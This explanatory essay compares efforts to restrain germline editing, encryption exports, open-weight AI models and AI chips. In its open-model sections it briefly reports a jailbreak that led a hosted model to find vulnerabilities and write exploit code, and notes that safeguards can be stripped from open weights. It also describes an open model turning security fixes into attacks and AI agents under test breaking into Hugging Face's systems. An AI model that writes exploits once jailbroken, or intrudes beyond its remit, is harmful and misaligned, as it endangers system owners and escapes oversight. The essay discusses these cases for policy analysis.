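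In 2017 a committee of the US academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, under strict conditions. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of ethics statements on heritable editing, found that few other groups would go that far and that most opposed any use at the time.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reports that he met two couples there on 10 June 2017 to discuss an experiment that he told them might sound scary. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter white blood cells. On 25 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana. In *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui’s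 CRISPR babies*, Greely recounts that Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, met him the next morning and thought he seemed surprised by the criticism.

He reportedly believed that his project satisfied the American report of 2017. *Ethics assessment in research proposals adopting CRISPR technology*, a paper from 2019, also describes the academies as having given the "go ahead" for altering embryos if numerous conditions were met. But his experiment did not meet those conditions, which required that parents have no reasonable alternative and that scientists only change a disease-causing gene into a version common among healthy people. The twins' father had HIV, which is not a genetic disease. He Jiankui's secrecy also suggests that he expected other scientists to object.

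Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, examined the data He presented in Hong Kong. They found no medical need for the edit, because a man with HIV can have healthy children through established fertility treatment. Some Europeans carry a natural CCR5 variant that gives resistance to HIV, but He does not appear to have tried to reproduce it. He cut the gene and let the cell repair it imperfectly, which created new variants with unknown effects. Lulu kept one normal copy, so she probably gained little protection. Mice without CCR5 are more vulnerable to some other viruses.

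He also could not show that the edits had worked as intended. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and it can edit some cells of an embryo but not others, a condition called mosaicism. He tested a few cells from each embryo before implantation, but those cells might have differed from the rest. Twelve of the 19 embryos he tested still had unedited copies of the gene.

The parents were in a poor position to judge these risks. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, their consent form ran to 23 pages of technical language but did not discuss the risk of cutting DNA in the wrong place or a common way for couples to avoid passing on HIV. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the value of the fertility treatment, care and allowances they received at $40,000. Chinese investigators later found that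 He had forged the ethics approval.

### The people who knew

Cohen reported that a publicist He Jiankui had hired later listed about five dozen people outside the project who had known or suspected what he was doing. One was Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate. According to emails described in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019), Mello learned of the pregnancy and objected to the experiment, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies.

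It was therefore possible to detect the experiment, but it was unclear whom a worried colleague should tell. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, proposed an international channel for such warnings. A warning would still have needed to reach an authority willing to intervene before the births.

More people also had to hold back than in 1974, when most of those able to do the forbidden experiments knew one another. Wang and Yang, who edited genes in China, had not known He to be active in their field or to have published notable work in it. CRISPR had become easy enough that an outsider with money and access to a fertility clinic could use it.

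### Punishment and new rules

China ordered He's team to stop work within days of the announcement. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, according to *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors*. Two embryologists who had worked with him received lesser sentences.

The court had to convict He Jiankui under a law against unlicensed medicine because China's specific ban on implanting edited embryos was in a 2003 guideline with no criminal penalty. Parliament added a rule on embryo research to the Civil Code in May 2020 and made implanting an edited embryo a crime that December. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls this "retrospective legislation" that justifies He's imprisonment, but his conviction did not depend on the new law.

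Scientists disagreed about what to do next. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment, but their closing statement said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, Eric Lander and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow any for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement at home.

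Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 committee, thought a formal moratorium would be too rigid for a fast-moving science. Doudna did not sign either, and later argued that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that governments needed to regulate. He Jiankui's case supports her argument, since another voluntary declaration would hardly have stopped someone who had ignored the first one. But the proposal did ask governments to act, and its fixed term would have given countries time to write the laws she wanted.

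No global moratorium followed. The third summit, held in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. Its organisers did not repeat the call for a pathway to trials.

National policies were already more restrictive than this dispute suggests. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 70 prohibited heritable editing, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The other 31 had no clear position or no policy. These totals include guidelines as well as laws, so a country could count as prohibiting the practice without being able to punish anyone for it, as was the case under China's 2003 guideline.

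### Births since 2018

A second woman was pregnant when He Jiankui announced the twins, and the court confirmed in 2019 that a third baby had been born. Nobody appears to have credibly documented another birth from a gene-edited embryo since then.

A gene-edited baby could be born without the public knowing. The baby would not look different from other babies, and a clinic that broke the law would have good reason to hide the birth. The world learned of the twins because He Jiankui wanted recognition and journalists were investigating him. Outsiders know little even about these children. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reported that Chinese censors were removing posts in which people asked what had happened to the twins.

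At least one other scientist, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov, wanted to try heritable editing, and proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. The Russian authorities did not approve the work, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead. The Scientist reported that fertility clinics had also asked He for advice.

### Companies and a new moratorium call

By 2025 investors were funding research that might lead to gene-edited babies. Preventive, a San Francisco company, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu* ("Children to Order"), which relays reports from British and American newspapers. The company was reportedly considering research in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to implant embryos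 and will publish its safety results before considering trials.

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names two other companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York, which tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos that families with inherited diseases donated. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift a ban that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

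Newer editing methods are more precise than the one He used, but NPR reports that most scientists still consider it too early to make gene-edited babies. Robin Lovell-Badge, another member of the 2015 committee, worries that Origin is moving too fast and giving families false hope. The legal scholar R. Alta Charo fears that patients will travel to clinics in countries with weaker rules. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doubts that the companies are honest and thinks their real aim is to improve babies. Tie denies that this is Origin's aim.

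In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists their proposals, which include stronger national bans, limits on access to equipment and materials, and no funding or academic credit for researchers who defy the norm. The call has no legal force, but part of the industry has a commercial reason to support restraint. These organisations represent companies that treat patients with somatic editing, and those companies could lose public trust after another scandal.

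Japan's guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no penalties. In July 2026 parliament made implanting them a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. The ban takes effect in July 2027 and leaves laboratory research legal under government supervision, the Ukrainian news site UA.News reports. There is still no worldwide treaty on heritable gene editing. In the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards with credible international oversight, as *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports.

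### Did the norm fail?

If the norm was meant to prevent any such birth, it failed. Neither of the main conditions set in 2015 had been met, dozens of people had some idea of what was happening, and the authorities acted only after the twins were born. The case also fits the pattern of the unilateralist's curse, since He Jiankui went ahead after badly overestimating the value of the project. Punishing him could not undo the edits, which the children may one day pass on.

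The norm has worked much better at limiting the spread of embryo editing. Doctors in many countries were offering in vitro fertilisation (IVF) eight years after the first IVF birth in 1978, whereas no clinic is known to offer embryo editing eight years after He's announcement. He's experiment led China to replace a weak guideline with a criminal law, and it did not become a precedent that others could cite.

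The comparison with IVF exaggerates the effect of the norm, because many more couples needed IVF. The behaviour of people who did want to edit embryos is better evidence. Rebrikov sought approval and did not proceed without it. The American companies say they are doing only research, and Origin is trying to change the law before it offers treatment. So the norm and the laws behind it have probably delayed the practice, though nobody knows by how much. The norm will be harder to maintain if a company obtains good safety data and finds a government willing to let it proceed.

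### Why restraint was easier here

To produce a child from an edited embryo, a scientist needs a fertility clinic, doctors and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, and any of them may refuse or report him. Governments already license clinics and can close them. Someone developing a dangerous technology alone, on a computer or in a private workshop, may not need anyone's cooperation.

Most couples also have a good alternative to gene editing. A clinic can test their IVF embryos for a known mutation and implant one that lacks it. If one parent has a single copy of a mutation, and one copy is enough to cause disease, each embryo has about a 50% chance of not inheriting it. With five embryos, the chance that at least one lacks the mutation is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Screening doesn't work for everyone. NPR describes Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who went through several rounds of IVF to avoid passing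 on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. They obtained one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy, then invested in Origin. Such cases are uncommon, however, which makes gene editing easier to withhold than a technology with no good substitute.

Demand could grow if parents wanted to improve their children as well as avoid disease. Some companies already screen embryos for traits such as height and IQ. A meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 drew about 100 people, some interested in engineering smarter and stronger children. Scientists cannot yet engineer such traits reliably, because many genes, each with a small effect, influence them.

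A government gains no quick military advantage from edited embryos. Even if editing could make people more capable, the children would take about twenty years to grow up, so a country whose rival went first would have time to respond. China could imprison He Jiankui without worrying about falling behind in an arms race.

One violation also did limited damage. He Jiankui may have harmed three children, but the edits can spread only through their descendants, and other countries had time to strengthen their laws. If a single violation could start a pandemic, the first one might do most of the damage before any law could change.

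## Encryption software and open-weight AI models, which anyone can copy

Anyone with a place to store a computer file can copy it, whereas producing a gene-edited baby requires other people's help. Software therefore comes closest to being impossible to control once it has been released. In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country.

### Encryption as a munition

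Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used it. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first meeting to share a key.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want cryptography research to spread. Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the agency tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding it. An engineering society was also warned that its symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the NSA began talking to universities, and academics accepted a limited security review of their work. Gregory Breit had won similar cooperation from physicists in 1940, but his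 committee could cite the war as a justification. The agreement on cryptography weakened as businesses found uses for encryption and felt shut out of the decisions.

US law treated strong encryption as a munition and, as the software security company Corgea points out, put it on the same export list as fighter jets and missiles. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them all. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in about eight days, using his institute's spare computing time. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values, so trying them all with the same computing power would take far longer than the universe has existed.

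In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies of PGP that people already had.

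The rules were also hard to apply to printed text. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Readers abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version in 1997. Activists also printed a few lines of encryption code on T-shirts, and wearing one abroad might have counted as exporting arms.

Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student in California, argued in court that the government could not require a licence to publish it, because code is speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The full appeals court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution's protection of free speech covers source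 code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The court cases put pressure on the government but did not end the controls.

Business needs probably mattered more, since banks and online shops needed strong encryption and American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1996 a report from the US National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. In January 2000 the government let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. Programmers could also publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

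### What the export rules delayed

Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users could still get it. Software companies had to obey the law, so Netscape gave most foreign customers a web browser with weak 40-bit keys, and most people used whatever came with their software. Those who wanted stronger encryption could download PGP, a free program. The rules delayed strong encryption in mass products for most of a decade after PGP became available.

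This helped an intelligence agency that wanted to read large amounts of ordinary traffic, but it was much less useful against a spy or a terrorist, who had the most reason to find a better program. A similar rule for a dangerous AI capability might keep the capability from nearly everyone and still fail if the few people who got around the rule could do most of the harm.

The controls also weakened security at home. American companies were slower to build strong encryption into their products, and some standards included a weak "export-grade" option. Researchers were still finding vulnerabilities linked to these options in 2015 and 2023, long after the government had relaxed the rules.

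One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, so the government could not have stopped strong encryption by restricting a few suppliers. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations have. Such a model is therefore much harder to create than an encryption program, but people can copy it in the same way once its developer publishes it.

### Publishing a model's weights

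An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them until the model performs well. The largest language models have a trillion weights or more, but these are still stored as computer files. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Running a model of that size takes expensive equipment, though people can rent it. Smaller models also improve quickly. In August 2025, a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the development of AI.)

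Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can run and modify these models, but they can't fully reconstruct how the developers made them.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. This lets the developer watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, and withdraw the model altogether, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers permanently. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to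 switch to it. People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

A government could still order websites to delete an open model and cloud companies to stop running it. These orders would probably reduce casual use, as the export rules did for strong encryption. They would not remove copies from private computers, and a person planning a serious crime would have good reason to keep one.

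### How far open models are behind

If open models were many years behind closed ones, society would have years to prepare for each new capability before anyone could copy it. Researchers estimate this lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's test score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available for download on 4 November 2026. It scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

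The lag on the day of a release is therefore shorter than the average lag. If a new open model comes out every three months and is two months behind at release, the lag grows from two months to five before the next release and averages three and a half.

Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in the first part of 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla found a similar lag, about 4.4 months, from data on the length of tasks AI models can complete.

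AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which include finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In 2025 it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The best open model it tested in 2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. It matched a model released almost seven months earlier when AISI tested whether models could carry out a long attack on a simulated company network by themselves. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

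AISI's results cover only cyber capabilities, and a lag of months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

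The most recent evidence does not show a steady trend. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open, could fall as much as nine months behind. It gives two reasons: Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips, and American developers are making it harder to train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

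All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the best private models is probably longer.

### What a few months are worth

A capability that a company withholds today may be available for download within months, unless other developers also withhold it. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had measured. If open models lag by four to seven months, equally capable ones would appear between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those advances. Epoch's October estimate was at the slow end of AISI's range, so the delay may have been longer for such a large jump.

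Defenders can use a delay like this to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a later model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had an equally capable model. The benefit depends on how quickly everyone else installs the fixes.

A security fix can help an attacker because it reveals where the weakness was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. The attacks worked against six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. Even with months of warning, defenders are still exposed if an attacker with an open model can build an attack before the fix reaches users.

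### Withdrawing a hosted model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. The US government had ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

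The order came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two models shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards that made it suitable for general release. A serious jailbreak could therefore have given the public some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations.

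Anthropic denied that this had happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so the public explanation comes largely from the company, which had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic later tested other models and said that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its leading models. If Anthropic was right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could use another model.

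The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce between the company and the government.

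The government used export law, as it had against PGP, but this time the weights were on servers that the company controlled. The government could therefore disable a product used around the world in a matter of hours and require changes before it returned. If the model had been open, the government could have ordered the developer to stop distributing the weights, but people who already had them could have kept using them.

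The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export law usually concerns goods or technical information that people send abroad, while a foreign user of a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. He raised the possibility that a model's answers count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objected that the order named the models but did not say which controlled items their answers might help to develop.

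Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a clear process. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It said that under that standard, companies would have to stop releasing almost all new models.

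Fable 5 was also easier to withdraw than an older model would have been, because it had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. If hospitals and banks had relied on it for years, a sudden suspension might itself have been dangerous. Withdrawing a model can't take back answers it has already given or recover stolen weights.

### The case for openness

The suspension also helps explain why some people prefer open models. An order from Washington cut off users in other countries who had no say in it. A company or government that keeps its own copy of an open model avoids this risk and does not have to send private data to the developer.

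Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares AI today with the early web, which it says one company tried to control. Its examples of how people use open models include a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone without a signal. These uses need far less capable models than those that worry security agencies, so they are a good reason to reject a general ban on open models but do little to support publishing the most dangerous ones.

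Openness also increases competition and lowers prices. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, which did not get as far in the attack. Customers who can switch to a cheaper model have more bargaining power with the largest companies, but criminals can get the same low prices.

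Publishing weights spreads the ability to use a model more than the ability to make one. The leading open models still come from a few well-funded companies with their own interests. Chinese open models were already prominent in October 2025, and a year later Meta published an open version of Muse Spark, which it had kept closed since April 2026. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* presents this partly as an effort to keep American models competitive, since the country whose models developers prefer could shape technical standards. Even so, any one company has less power when there are ten suppliers of powerful AI, and copies that none of them can switch off, than when there are only two suppliers.

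Another argument for publishing weights is that it lets outsiders examine the model. Some safety research, including work done by AISI, requires access to the weights. A developer could give selected researchers access without publishing the weights, but it would then choose who examined its product. Governments could address much of this concern for the most dangerous models by requiring developers to give independent examiners access.

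One argument for open models is that they help people defend computers as well as attack them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defences.

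Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can use a new model during an attack, but a small hospital may wait months to install an update. Defenders would be worse off against a model that could help someone make a new disease, because nobody can send out an update that protects every human body.

A developer can offer a hosted version of a model first, observe how people misuse it, give defenders time to prepare, and publish the weights later if the danger proves manageable. Koh and Sanguanmoo's analysis of irreversible technology supports this order, because a hosted release provides information while the developer can still withdraw the model. The delay would be easier to justify for a dangerous cyber model than for a translation model, where the developer would learn little about catastrophic misuse.

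### Who would have to hold back

A delay by one company achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. By Raschka's figures, if no Chinese weights had been available on 3 December 2026, the best open model would have been Amazon's and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. If American companies had published nothing, the lag would still have been 93 days. A much longer delay would therefore need restraint from developers in both countries. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and restraint is harder here because a company may gain customers by publishing first.

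The US government does not yet ask for such restraint. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly did not cover open ones. Open models therefore faced looser rules, even though nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

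Companies sometimes decide for their own reasons to open or close their models. While Meta was opening Muse Spark, the Chinese company Alibaba, known for its open models, released its large Qwen 4 only as a hosted service, Tom's Hardware reports. If more leading open developers did the same, open models could lag further behind the frontier without any agreement between governments, but one company that kept publishing models near the frontier would be enough to keep the lag short.

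## Advanced AI chips as a means of control

Anyone can copy a finished AI model, but training a new one at the frontier takes a great deal of computing power. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. Only a few companies can make such chips, so governments can limit AI development by restricting access to them. The United States has done this since 2022 to hold China back. Some researchers want to use such restrictions to halt frontier training everywhere, including in the United States.

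### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI, although Google, Amazon and AMD also design their own. Nvidia has no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. According to Mint, shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss.

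A processor also needs a fast supply of data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory, made from stacked memory chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory. A factory then joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video, cites an estimate that four chip designers took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. A government that wanted to limit AI chips without disrupting the supply of phones and laptops might therefore do better to restrict high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging than processors.

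A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany could control most of this supply chain. But the industry also needs minerals that China mines or refines, and China has restricted exports of some of these, including gallium and germanium, during its trade disputes with the United States.

### American export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. The rules also applied to many foreign companies, because their products depended on American technology. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted their own equipment makers. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China.

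The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power, slowed the connections and sold the new versions in China. The US government closed this gap in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

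American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's government issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but Trump's government cancelled it before it took effect. Trump's government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

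Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. A company in Beijing, for example, can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and send its work there over the internet. In November 2026 the US government issued new curbs on chips in data centres in third countries. The curbs came days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is too early to tell whether the curbs have reduced remote access.

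Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate of 140,000 is more than the 100,000 in Fithian's estimate for Astra, though smuggled chips are older and spread among many buyers. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, also obtained a large stock of processors that TSMC had apparently made for another customer.

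### Have the controls worked?

Chinese developers have kept making better models. In December 2024 one of them, DeepSeek, released V3, which came close to the best American models, and reported training it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the 2022 rule, and the US government allowed its sale to China until late 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore showed a fault in that rule and how much good engineers can do with limited hardware, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

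ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and read what American researchers publish.

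China is also trying to do without the foreign supply chain. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy of generating cheap power, producing more chips at home and using open models that need less compute. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, has made fairly advanced processors with older lithography machines, though at a higher cost and with more defects. Fithian told Nautilus that China has probably come closer than any other country to having the whole supply chain at home, but still isn't very close. He also said all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone.

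Chinese companies do not yet seem to train many leading models on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. The only notable developer it recorded as training on Huawei's Ascend chips was Z.ai (Zhipu). This count is uncertain because many developers do not disclose their hardware, and a Chinese company with smuggled chips has a good reason not to.

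The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by making compute scarcer and more expensive, but nobody can separate this effect from the effects of differences in money, talent and experience. The controls have not stopped China from producing models less than a year behind the best.

### Slowing a rival and slowing the technology

Export controls affect who gets AI chips far more than how many the world makes. Demand has exceeded supply for years, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China usually goes to another buyer, often an American company training its own frontier models. American controls can therefore succeed completely against China without delaying the most capable AI systems at all. Nuclear exporters also restricted what other countries could build while some of them kept their own weapons, but by then the race to build the first bomb was over.

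Some people who want to slow AI development also support chip controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to give safety work more time. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it cannot overtake those companies while they do this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly want to extend the American lead to allow more time for managing risks, and to develop ways of verifying agreements. This reasoning depends on the leader using its lead to slow down, but a government could instead use it to get further ahead.

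ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent, which casts doubt on the common assumption that Chinese progress would continue unchanged. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. Limiting the compute that American companies use for development would shrink their lead, though ChinaTalk thinks it probably wouldn't eliminate it. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has seen how quickly Chinese companies would advance without American models to follow.

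The controls may also make a worldwide halt harder to enforce. The longer they last, the more reason Chinese companies have to develop their own lithography machines and memory. If they succeed, foreign suppliers will no longer be able to stop Chinese chip production, and a halt would depend entirely on China agreeing to limit its own factories. If China can still get advanced chips from abroad, it has less need for its own supply chain, but it also has more chips for training AI.

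### A treaty that limits training

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. The researchers want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. They estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

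The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

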